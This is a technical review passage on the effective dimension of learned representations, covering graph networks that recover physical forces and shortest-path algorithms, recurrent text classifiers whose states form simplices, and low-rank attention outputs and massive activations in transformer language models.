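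Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four inner products but different values for some of the other six quantities. The networks had identical outputs and identical activity along *m* and *u*, and adding noise to the input did not reveal a difference. They diverged only when training began, because the other six quantities affect how the weights change. During training, one network's error plateaued for a while and the other's did not.

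The equivalence concerns the two weights in the sum, so the effective dimension of the full state can still differ. Lengthening *u*, and changing *v* and *z* to compensate, stretches the activity in one direction without changing the output, much as rescaling a single unit does.

### Why fit alone did not give the vector sizes

Li and colleagues could not determine the right number of structural parameters from how well the networks fit. Local precision is a property of a node, so a node should need one parameter, yet networks with no node parameters could fit just as well. The best design with two-number messages had no node parameters and eight per edge. Because each edge has its own parameters, the parameters of the edges arriving at a node can also store that node's precision. Such a network has no node parameters to use as input to a node translator.

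Their preliminary results suggest using performance on new graphs instead. A translator with too few parameters can't fully specify the new network, and one with too many may specify it wrongly, so only the right sizes should give accurate predictions. They also predicted that couplings with four free numbers, as in a model of interacting angles, would need at least four parameters per edge.

### Recovering couplings without known examples

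A translator needs true values from some graphs, which are mostly unavailable for a brain. In their follow-up, Raju and colleagues avoided this requirement by building the interpretation into the model. Their simulated brain has 500 recorded neurons, whose joint activity represents ten hidden variables, each spread over all the neurons. The model assumes that the variables exchange messages, that each pair has a single coupling, and that all pairs share one message function, a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The method estimates all of these from the neurons' activity and the inputs. It also recovers the number of variables, since the model predicted new data best when it had ten.

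The first solution fitted the activity extremely well, but its couplings and message coefficients were wrong. The true message function explains one reason:

$$M = 2Jx_j + 4J^2\,x_j(1 - x_j)(1 - 2x_i)$$

Here *J* is the coupling between variables *i* and *j*, and $x_i$ is the estimated probability that variable *i* is "yes". Doubling every coupling and changing the coefficients 2 and 4 to 1 and 1 leaves every message the same, so no recording, however long, could distinguish the two versions. Other combinations of changes had very small effects on the predictions, so the data barely constrained them either.

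Raju and colleagues resolved most of this ambiguity by preferring a message function with few terms. They first excluded one troublesome group of terms, then repeatedly removed the least important remaining term until the penalised error stopped falling. The resulting couplings and coefficients closely matched the true ones. The preference was correct here because the true function has few terms, but if a brain uses a more complicated rule, the same procedure could give a simple but wrong answer.

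Inputs with a wide range of strengths worked best. Weak inputs kept the dynamics almost linear, which hid the nonlinear terms that distinguish one algorithm from another, and strong inputs overwhelmed the interactions between variables. A generic network, which has no graph and no couplings to read out, could also reproduce the activity given plenty of data. With only 100 short sequences, the models with message passing predicted new activity much better, which is some evidence for the structure they assume.

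Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with graph networks in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*. They simulated moving particles and trained shared functions together with a two-number vector for each particle. For particles attracting one another by gravity, a search for short formulas recovered the inverse-square law and 16 different masses, with an R² of 1.00 for the masses. The electric force between two particles depends on their charges only through the product. The simulated charges of −1, 1 and 2 therefore produce the same forces as 1, −1 and −2, and the data can't determine the overall sign.

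Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, extended the method to simulated neurons. Because each learned function returns a single number, they could plot the functions directly, without principal components. Each connection has one learned weight, which they could compare with the true weight without a translator. In a network of 1,000 neurons of four types, the learned weights matched the true ones with an R² of 1.00, and the neurons' vectors formed four clusters that identified every neuron's type. Giving all neurons the same fixed vector lowered the R² for the weights to 0.92.

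Training alone did not ensure that neurons with similar functions had similar vectors, so every four rounds the procedure grouped neurons by the shape of their learned functions, gave each group a common vector and retrained the function. Several penalties ruled out unwanted alternatives. One favoured signalling functions that never decrease, because reversing both the function and the weights gives the same predictions.

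The network recovered the weights much more accurately than it made long-range forecasts. Starting from activity outside its training data, it predicted 400 time points with an R² of 0.94, but by 800 points small errors had accumulated and the R² was only 0.36. By contrast, the unpenalised network of Li and colleagues produced accurate outputs but had unreadable parameters.

These successes also depend on recording nearly the whole system. In one of the earlier experiments, the method identified three types of particle almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 67% when 10% of the particles were hidden.

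## Forces and shortest paths: dimension in other graph networks

In a simulation of moving particles, the obvious message for one particle to send another is the force between them. A force has two components in a plane and three in space, so we know how many dimensions a graph network's messages should need to predict the motion. We also know what a network must track to find shortest paths, because the standard algorithm keeps one distance for each node.

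### Why messages of the right size must carry the force

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles that interact through springs, electric charges or gravity-like attraction. Each particle is a node, and its state lists its position, velocity, mass and charge. The update function outputs the receiving particle's acceleration. The network was trained only to predict these accelerations, so it was never given the force between any pair of particles.

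The messages could still end up encoding those forces, for a reason that Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, had already sketched. If we ignore mass, a particle's acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it. A network that predicts perfectly therefore satisfies

$$\sum_j f_{ij} = U\Big(s_i, \sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the force on particle *i* from particle *j*. With only one other particle present, this becomes $f_{ij} = U(s_i, m_{ij})$. Substituting that into the left side gives

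$$\sum_j U(s_i, m_{ij}) = U\Big(s_i, \sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

Applying *U* to each message and adding the results is thus the same as adding the messages and applying *U* once. A continuous function with this property is linear, so *U* multiplies the message by some matrix *A*, which may depend on the receiving particle's state. If the message has as many numbers as the force, *A* is square. It must be invertible, because forces can point in any direction and multiplying by *A* must be able to produce all of them. Then $m_{ij} = A^{-1}f_{ij}$, so the message is a linear transform of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy.

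If *A*⁻¹ stretches forces much more in one direction than in the other, two-number messages can have an effective dimension close to 1 even though both numbers matter. Rescaling a single unit can have the same effect.

The argument assumes correct predictions for any number of particles, but each network trains on a fixed number. With four particles, every message can contain an extra constant *b*, because the update function can subtract 3*b* from the sum. Wide messages need not encode forces at all. If each sender writes its mass and position into a different part of the message, the sum is a list of the senders' properties, and the update function can compute the forces from it. That calculation may fail when another particle is added.

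Cranmer and colleagues tested this in their earlier paper with an inverse-square force in three dimensions. They trained networks on four or six bodies and then changed the number of bodies. As they added bodies, errors grew sharply in networks whose messages had more than three numbers, but much less in networks whose messages had two or three. This is indirect evidence that the wide messages did not carry forces.

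### Four ways to train the same network

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues examined the messages directly and compared four training schemes. In the standard scheme, each message is 100 unconstrained numbers. The bottleneck scheme limits each message to two numbers for two-dimensional problems and three for three-dimensional ones.

The other two schemes start with 100 numbers per message and discourage the network from using them all. One adds a sparsity penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a message. The messages (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 7 and 5, so the penalty is smaller for the message with a zero. A penalty on squared size, like the one Li and colleagues put on their structural parameters, would be the same for both. The second scheme, called KL after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds random noise to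 each number and penalises any departure from pure noise.

To analyse a trained network, Cranmer and colleagues picked the two or three message coordinates with the highest variance or, for the KL model, the two or three furthest from pure noise. They then fitted each coordinate as a weighted sum of the components of the true force. The table gives the R² of these fits.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | Sparsity penalty | KL |
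|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

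The bottleneck works for every force, as expected from the argument. The sparsity penalty, which doesn't require choosing the right size in advance, works almost as well except on charged particles, where it fails completely.

Prediction accuracy does not reflect these differences. For springs in two dimensions, the test errors were 0.047 for the standard scheme, 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for the sparsity penalty, though KL did much worse, at 1.7. The network with the sparsity penalty predicted charged particles in three dimensions slightly better than the bottleneck network did, so it had learned the task without putting the force in its strongest coordinates.

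Cranmer and colleagues do not explain the failure on charges. A penalty of fixed strength has less influence when the prediction error is large, and the error was very large for charges in two dimensions. But in three dimensions the error was smaller for charges than for the inverse-square force, where the penalty worked, so the size of the error can't be the whole explanation.

### How strong coordinates can miss the force

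The standard scheme's messages could still have contained the force despite the low values. The update function needs the force to predict the acceleration, but it can combine all 100 numbers in a message, while the test covered two or three of them separately.

Suppose a message has two numbers, *f* + *z* and *z*, where *f* is the force, with variance 1, and *z* is an irrelevant quantity independent of *f*, with variance 25. The force explains 1/26 of the variance of *f* + *z*, an R² of about 0.04, and none of the variance of *z*. But an update function can recover the force exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. The effective dimension of these messages is 1.02, and the one direction with high variance is almost entirely *z*.

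The test also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it ranks individual message numbers, rather than their principal components, by variance. Two of the top-ranked numbers may therefore be near copies of each other. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) found such a case in *SymTorch* when they repeated the experiment in two dimensions. In their standard network for springs, the top two numbers both reflected only the vertical part of the force. The horizontal part must have been somewhere among the other 98. Fitting the force as a weighted sum of all 100 numbers would show whether a linear readout could recover it, but not whether the force dominates the variance.

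### From messages to a formula

Calculating R² requires knowing the true force. When the force is unknown, symbolic regression can search for a formula that reproduces the messages. The program that Cranmer and colleagues used randomly combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division, keeps the combinations that fit best, and modifies them over many generations. They gave it 5,000 examples of a message coordinate, each with the masses, charges and relative positions of the two particles.

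Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so the program reports the best one at each level of complexity, measured by the number of symbols in the formula. Part of the list for the 1/*r* force in two dimensions is shown below, where $m_2$ is the sender's mass, Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the particles along the two axes, and *r* is their total distance.

| Complexity | Formula for one message coordinate | Mean error |
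|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² | 31.17 |
| 10 | −15.6*m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula at which the logarithm of the error drops most per added unit of complexity. The drop is 0.84 per unit from complexity 14 to 16 but only 0.05 from 16 to 18, so they choose the formula with complexity 16. Since Δ*x*/*r* and Δ*y*/*r* give the direction of the force, this formula is a weighted sum of the two components of a 1/*r* force.

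The search succeeded for all eight bottleneck networks and for none of the standard ones. It also succeeded for six of the networks trained with the sparsity penalty, failing on the two with charges. Running the program directly on the particle data, without a network, produced meaningless formulas. The network helps because it splits the problem into a message function and an update function. If each has a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

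The sender's mass appears in the formula but the receiver's does not, although the simulated force is proportional to both. Tan and colleagues found the same omission and explained that a message function can compute either the force, leaving the update function to divide by the receiver's mass, or the acceleration, where the receiver's mass cancels. Both give the same predictions. This corresponds to the fact that *A* in the earlier derivation can depend on the receiving particle's state. Because the masses varied widely, the near-perfect R² values for the gravity-like forces suggest that the comparison used force per unit of the receiver's mass.

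In the repeat, the search recovered the right form of the law, sometimes with small flaws, for all eight coordinates under the bottleneck, six of eight under the sparsity penalty, and four of eight under each of the other two schemes. The unconstrained networks did better than in 2020 but were still unreliable.

Tan and colleagues also tried pruning, starting with messages of 100 numbers and repeatedly setting those with the lowest variance to zero during training. This recovered the right form for all eight coordinates, including those for charges. They present pruning as a way to avoid specifying the dimension in advance, but they say it continues until the message has the same dimension as the system. It's therefore unclear whether the method could find the right size for an unknown force.

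### When the right dimension is unknown

The sparsity penalty did find a dimension by itself in a cosmology problem. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on a simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, to predict how much denser than average each halo's surroundings were. One of the 100 numbers in each message had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the other 99 had standard deviations below 0.00000001. The effective dimension of the messages is therefore 1 to many decimal places.

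One is also the smallest possible size, and the quantity to predict is a single number, so the result is plausible but not surprising. The formula found from the messages was more informative. In it, each neighbouring halo contributes an amount that grows with its mass and shrinks with its distance. The formula's mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the fifth of the data with the densest surroundings, a search on the remaining messages produced the same type of formula. Its error on the withheld halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from.

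Some later work chooses a small message size in advance. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) typically fixes it at one or two numbers to make the search for equations easier, so a low dimension in such a network reflects the designer's assumption rather than something the network learned. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review of the field, still gives forces as the standard interpretation of sparse messages.

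Transformers, the networks behind language models, have no messages confined to pairs of bodies. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict planetary orbits, and it was accurate even for solar systems it had never seen. When they trained it further to output forces, symbolic regression found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) obtained representations of Newtonian force by restricting a transformer's input to the most recent positions. Given a long history, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits instead. As with the graph networks, a transformer could predict accurately without representing the correct force, and it learned to represent that force when the information available to it was constrained.

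### A network trained on shortest paths

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest route from a source node to every other node of a graph whose edges have lengths, or weights. Each node keeps an estimate of its distance from the source, which starts at zero for the source and at infinity elsewhere. At every step, each node checks whether going through a neighbour would be shorter:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\; \min_u\big(d_u + w(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

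Suppose the edge from A to B has a weight of 0.5, the edge from B to C 0.2, and the edge from A to C 0.9. The estimated distance from A to C is 0.9 after one step and 0.7 after two, when the route through B becomes available. For each node, the algorithm also records which neighbour comes just before it on the best route.

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, trained a graph network to imitate this algorithm one step at a time. Every node has a state of 128 numbers. A node combines the messages it receives by taking the largest value at each position, instead of adding them. This maximum is the network's only nonlinear operation. It is enough in principle, because the smallest of several distances is minus the largest of their negatives.

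To follow whole graphs, they first pooled the states over the nodes. For each of the 128 coordinates, they took the largest value at any node. This gives each graph one vector of 128 numbers at each step. The vector may not match the state of any node, because its coordinates can come from different nodes.

### Two arrangements of the same states

Mirjanić and colleagues arranged the pooled states for principal component analysis in two ways. Suppose 1,000 graphs each take five steps. The step-wise table has a row for every graph at every step, which makes 5,000 rows and 128 columns. The trajectory-wise table has one row for each graph and places its five vectors side by side, which makes 1,000 rows and 640 columns. (Mirjanić and colleagues compared only graphs that finish after the same number of steps, so that all the rows have the same length.)

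For random graphs, the first three principal components held 96.4% of the variance in the step-wise arrangement and 63.5% in the trajectory-wise one. Mirjanić and colleagues do not report participation ratios, but these shares imply an effective dimension between about 1.1 and 3.2 step-wise, and between about 2.5 and 7.4 trajectory-wise.

The difference arises because centring removes the movement shared by all graphs only in the trajectory-wise table. For example, a single coordinate might go from 0 to 10 in one graph and from 1 to 11 in another. In the step-wise table, all four values share a column and have a variance of 25.25, of which 25 comes from the shared movement between steps. In the trajectory-wise table, each step has its own column, so subtracting the column means removes that movement and leaves a variance of 0.25 per column. The step-wise figure therefore mostly reflects the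 path that all graphs follow, while the trajectory-wise figure reflects how graphs differ from one another.

Most of the common movement happens in the first few steps. The states from the fifth step onward almost coincide, as they settle towards an end point that differs somewhat from graph to graph. The algorithm's estimates similarly stop changing once it has found all the shortest routes.

Mirjanić and colleagues compare both percentages with 2.3%, the share that three of 128 equal components would hold. That baseline is right for the step-wise table, but the trajectory-wise table has 128 columns for each step. With five steps, three of 640 equal components would hold 0.5%, so comparing 63.5% with 2.3% understates how far it is from an even spread.

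The trajectory-wise figure also depends heavily on the pooling. Taking the smallest value over the nodes instead of the largest made almost no difference, but taking the mean raised it from 63% to 94%. A mean over many nodes cancels much of the variation specific to single nodes. Neither figure gives the dimension of the states at individual nodes, because the pooling has already combined them.

A more complex network, which chose the right route more than 97% of the time, had a similar structure, with slightly more variance in the leading components. The simpler network was right about 93% of the time and failed systematically on long routes. It chose the wrong route whenever it predicted a distance above 1.5. Its states were low-dimensional, and it had learned an approximate version of the algorithm that worked over a limited range.

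### Scaling the weights and reweighting the graph

Some changes to a graph leave the algorithm's decisions unchanged. For instance, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies all the distances by that number too, but doesn't change which route is shortest. Mirjanić and colleagues took one random graph and scaled its weights by factors between 1/2 and 1. At each step, the resulting states lay on a one-dimensional curve, which was bent rather than straight.

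Almost any network, trained or not, would produce such a curve, because only one number varies in the input. The result confirms that the states vary smoothly with the scale, but their dimension is not evidence that the network has learned the symmetry.

The other change is less obvious. Assign an arbitrary number *h* to every node and replace each weight with

$$\hat w(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

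Along a route, the *h* of every intermediate node is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The length of every route from the source *s* to a node *v* therefore changes by the same amount, *h*(*s*) − *h*(*v*), and the shortest route stays the shortest. In the example above, setting *h* to 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, B and C changes the weights to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. The route through B shortens from 0.7 to 0.5, and the direct route from 0.9 to 0.7.

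Mirjanić and colleagues generated eight classes of graphs this way, each consisting of reweighted versions of one random graph. The states formed a clearly separate cluster for each class, and three components again held about 94% of the variance. Reweighting has one fewer free number than the graph has nodes, because adding the same constant to every *h* changes nothing. Yet within each cluster, the states seemed to vary mainly along a single direction. This reduction is more interesting than the one for scaling, because it does not follow from the number of free inputs.

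They interpret the clusters as evidence that the network groups graphs by how the algorithm runs on them. But the graphs in a class also have the same edges and similar weights, which could explain the clusters equally well. A better control would change the weights by the same amounts without preserving the algorithm's decisions. If those graphs clustered just as tightly, the algorithm's execution would not be the reason for the clusters.

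An untrained network would be another useful control, because *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that message passing lowered the effective rank of states even before training. Mirjanić and colleagues did perturb the states along the clusters' main directions, which lowered accuracy more than random perturbations did.

### The distance in a single chain of units

More recent work on the same algorithm examines the weights instead of the states. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a network that performs two steps of Bellman-Ford and takes the minimum over arriving messages. They trained it on graphs of at most six nodes, with a sparsity penalty on its weights, and tested it on graphs of up to 200. They then estimated how much each of its 18,240 connections affected its output, and joined the most influential ones into paths from input to output.

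Ten connections alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the whole network's 0.0578, and removing them raised the error to more than 21,000. Ten is also the smallest number that earlier theory allows for this design. It fits a single chain of units with five connections for each step. Two of the five bring in a neighbour's distance and the weight of the edge, and the other three pass on their sum. With a single chain, one number per node is sufficient, as it is in the algorithm.

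The penalty matters here too. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) found that networks trained with it approached a sparse version of the algorithm, while those trained without it did not and had higher errors on larger graphs. The sparse form can appear later than good performance. In He and colleagues' experiment, the whole network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the final ten connections did not work by themselves until about round 3,000. Before that, the network needed more connections.

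A sparse mechanism is not always the intended one. He and colleagues trained another network to find shortest distances and also to decide which nodes were reachable from the source, a task with its own standard algorithm. It classified every node in the test set correctly. But the 11 connections that mattered were nearly the same as before, and the output for reachability was simply

$$2.65 - 0.29 \times \text{distance unit}$$

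where the distance unit is the one that holds the network's estimate of the shortest distance. The network counted a node as reachable when that unit's activity was below about 9. Two tasks thus shared a single dimension of activity, and neither the accuracy nor the dimension would have revealed that the network had learned only one algorithm.

### What organises each space

Dimension measures different things in the force networks and the shortest-path analysis, because a vector of activity belongs to one edge in the former and to a whole graph at one step in the latter. In the force networks, the two or three dimensions of the messages are the directions in which one particle can push or pull another. A single linear transform fits the messages on all edges, because the states at the two ends already contain everything that distinguishes one pair from another, such as mass and position.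 If a pair of particles moves around enough, its messages alone should fill the same plane or space as the messages from all pairs together. Pooled and conditional analysis should then agree, unlike in the belief-propagation network, where each edge has its own path.

In the shortest-path analysis, a vector's position depends most on the time step, then on the graph. The algorithm computes a distance for each node, and pooling over nodes hides these distances. Analyzing each node's state at one fixed step would be closer to Li and colleagues' analysis. If the network represents distance along one main direction, the states of nodes at similar distances from the source should lie close together, even when the nodes are in different graphs.

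## Recurrent networks and language models

We know how many numbers describe a force before we train a network to predict motion. When a network classifies text, we can similarly use the labels to predict the effective dimension of its hidden states. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) explores this in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a single state after each word.

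### Running totals of evidence

The networks had states of 128 to 512 numbers. After the last word, a linear readout gives each class a score $y_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Aitken and colleagues found that networks sorting articles into three classes, such as politics, sport and business, have two-dimensional hidden states. They initially expected three dimensions, since a word such as "football" is evidence for one class and the network seems to need a running total for each. Two are enough because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, and *N* classes have *N* − 1 independent differences. For example, the scores (5, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 1) give the same probabilities, because subtracting 1 from every score divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number.

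To check this, they used an artificial language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. A phrase belongs to the class whose evidence word appears most often. With three classes, the hidden states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word hardly moved it. Networks trained on real news articles formed a similar but less regular triangle. Four classes gave a tetrahedron, and the pattern continued up to ten classes.

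The prediction changes if the labels don't exclude each other. A comment on Reddit can express admiration, approval, both or neither, so the network makes two separate decisions, and the total evidence matters as well as the difference. *N* such labels should therefore need *N* dimensions, so two need two dimensions, whereas two exclusive classes need only one. Networks trained on these two emotions did have two-dimensional states, but this result depended on balancing the data so that all four combinations were equally common.

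The networks trained on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars used two dimensions, although a single number from bad to good might seem enough for ordered ratings. One direction roughly corresponds to sentiment and the other to intensity. The word "horrible" changed the state differently from several uses of "poor", which would not happen if the network simply added up negative points.

| Labels | What the network tracks | Dimensions | Share of variance in them |
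|---|---|---|---|
| Three exclusive classes, artificial language | Relative evidence | 2 | Over 97% |
| *N* exclusive classes, up to ten | Relative evidence | *N* − 1 | Over 95% |
| Five star ratings, Yelp | Sentiment and intensity | 2 | Over 98% |
| Two independent emotions, Reddit | Evidence for each | 2 | Nearly all |

Aitken and colleagues got the same numbers from the training data alone. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and used a singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in the table of counts. Two patterns explained more than 95% of the variation for star ratings, and two were also enough for three classes of news. This prediction is stronger than the one from the softmax argument because it also covers related classes.

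A large share of the variance doesn't show that the network remembers anything along those directions, so they also examined how long a small disturbance to the state lasts. Near a state that the network would otherwise leave unchanged, a disturbance along certain directions shrinks by a factor |λ| with every word, and it lasts for roughly

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\left|\ln|\lambda|\right|}$$

words. A factor of 0.5 gives 1.4 words, and 0.99 gives about 100. In the three-class networks, only two directions preserved a disturbance for about the length of a document, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. This is good evidence that the two dimensions serve as the network's memory, and it doesn't rely on their variance.

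The labels determine how many quantities the task requires, but a network may use more or fewer dimensions. A strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters lowered the dimension, and a weak one let it rise.

### Choosing a measure by its answer

Aitken and colleagues compared several measures of dimension on the artificial tasks with two to ten classes: variance thresholds, the participation ratio (for all states together and for small neighbourhoods), the correlation dimension, and Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour estimate. They kept the 95% variance threshold and the global participation ratio because these came closest to *N* − 1. Because they selected the two measures this way, the measures' close agreement with *N* − 1 is weak evidence for the *N* − 1 rule. The triangles and the long-lasting directions are better evidence.

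The participation ratio and the 95% threshold both suit these shapes. If the states fill a regular triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent symmetrically, the variance is the same in all *N* − 1 directions, and the participation ratio is exactly *N* − 1. The 95% threshold also gives *N* − 1 as long as each direction holds more than 5% of the variance, which is true for up to 20 classes. Nearest-neighbour estimates are harder to get right because they need a great many points in nine dimensions. Phrases also contain whole numbers of evidence words, so the states may lie near a regular grid, and evenly spaced points can make these estimates badly wrong, as they did for modular addition.

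But neither of the preferred measures distinguishes a plane from a curve that bends within it. In a simpler artificial version of the star ratings, the only words were "good", "bad" and "neutral", and one score determined the label. With three classes, the states lay near a curve that bent around the origin of a plane, so a single variable took up two dimensions. The readout helps to explain the bend because it had no constant term. Along a straight line through the origin, every class's score would be proportional to the position on the line, so one class would have the highest score on one side of the origin, another would have it on the other side, and the third would never have it. On the bent curve, each class can have the highest score along its own stretch.

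Aitken and colleagues concluded that the two dimensions for real reviews did not come from sentiment alone, although sentiment alone could have produced them. They rejected this explanation because networks trained on the one-score language did not behave like networks trained on real reviews, while networks trained on a language with separate scores for sentiment and intensity did.

### Attention outputs as aggregated messages

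A transformer holds a state for every token position. We can treat the positions as nodes, with edges to each position from itself and all earlier ones. Each layer then updates the states in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, the equations are

$$a_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^h W_h s_j, \qquad s_i' = s_i + a_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(s_i')$$

Here *h* indexes the attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head has its own matrix $W_h$ and its own weights $\alpha_{ij}^h$, which depend on the states at both ends of the edge and sum to 1 over all senders *j*. Each term in the sum is a message, and the attention output $a_i$ is the aggregated message. The MLP, a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. Since the layer adds the attention output to the old state, both have the same ambient dimension. Researchers call the running total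 the residual stream.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the messages from one head can vary in at most 128 directions. Each layer has 32 heads, so together their messages could just fill the 4,096 dimensions of the state if the heads' directions didn't overlap. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) recorded 10 million vectors of each type from the model's middle layer and found that the messages fill well under 4,096 dimensions.

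| | Attention output | MLP output | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based effective rank, as a share of 4,096 | About 60% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Components needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, which made the model's predictions worse, and then restored the components in order of size. This is the most useful of the three comparisons because it measures the effect on predictions as well as the spread of the vectors. The predictions depended on only about two fifths of the directions in the attention output, but on nearly all of those in the state. Attention outputs also had the lowest effective rank in other layers and in models from the GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen families. Much of the reduction in rank comes from the matrix that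 writes the heads' results into the residual stream, because this matrix shrinks some directions far more than others.

The effective dimension of the attention outputs must be below 60% of 4,096, and it could be far below. The 60% figure comes from an entropy of the unsquared singular values, which gives a higher result than the participation ratio. If the singular values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entropy measure would give 82% of the ambient dimension, and the participation ratio would give 56%.

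*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also describes attention outputs as low-dimensional, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. However, it measures the queries, keys and values, the vectors from which attention computes its weights and messages. It divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, so one strong direction is enough to make the result low.

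Low-dimensional messages can still raise the effective dimension of the states that receive them. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where their states were most compressed. Adding the attention output raised the effective rank of the states by about 5% on average, and adding the MLP output lowered it by about 7%. The rank rose with attention and fell with the MLP in both models on all three data sets. For example, if states have variances of 8 and 1 along two axes, their effective dimension is 1.25. Adding an independent one-dimensional message with a variance of 3 along the second axis changes the variances to 8 and 4 and raises the effective dimension to 1.8.

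### The dip in the middle layers

Researchers have found different trends from the first layer to the last. Hadfield writes that Ansuini and colleagues saw the intrinsic dimension rise and then fall in trained networks. Hadfield's own measure, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, fell through the layers of two language models, BERT-base and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Skean and colleagues (2025) reported that the entropy of the spectrum dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. They suggested that the middle layers work as an information bottleneck, keeping what is relevant and discarding the rest.

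In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the dip to a single token. Language models often develop "massive activations", a few coordinates that are thousands of times larger than usual. These typically appear at the beginning-of-text marker, which makes the state there extremely long.

One long vector is enough to make a whole table of states look one-dimensional. Take the states for a single text, with one row per token and no centring. Let *M* be the squared length of the first row and *R* the total squared length of all the others. The direction of the first row accounts for at least *M* out of the total *M* + *R*, and the leading component accounts for at least as much. With *c* = *M*/*R*, its share is at least *c*/(*c* + 1), so the participation ratio of this table obeys

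$$\mathrm{PR} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right)^2$$

Suppose 1,000 ordinary tokens have states of length 1 and the first token has a state of length 1,000. Then *M* is 1,000,000, *R* is 1,000 and *c* is 1,000, so the participation ratio is at most 1.002, however varied the other 1,000 states are. Centring barely changes this, because about 99.9% of the long vector's squared length remains after we subtract the mean.

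Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved the corresponding limits for entropy and the leading component's share, which nearly matched the measured values in the compressed layers. Across six models, the entropy dropped at the same layers where the first token's state grew, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. Gemma 7B was unusual in reaching the same imbalance by shrinking the states of the other tokens.

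They also removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's state then stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This also removed the model's "attention sinks", heads that give most of their attention to the first token. In some models the massive activations develop in several stages, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to block every stage to eliminate the dip.

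This is strong evidence that the first token causes the dip in this measure, but it doesn't show whether the states of ordinary words become lower-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still describe the middle layers as compressing information, and note that simple linear classifiers work best on states from those layers. The middle layers may compress information, but the dip isn't evidence that they do. Removing the first row from the table, without changing the network, would be a more direct check.

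Pooled and conditional analyses give different results here too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that one layer abruptly enlarges the first token's state, which is nearly the same for every input. That position would have little variance if analysed separately, but most of the pooled variance comes from the difference between it and the other positions.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that massive activations act as fixed biases on which the network depends. An analysis can therefore leave them out and lose almost no information about how the other states vary, even when deleting them from the network would disrupt its computation.

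### When one coordinate holds most of the variance

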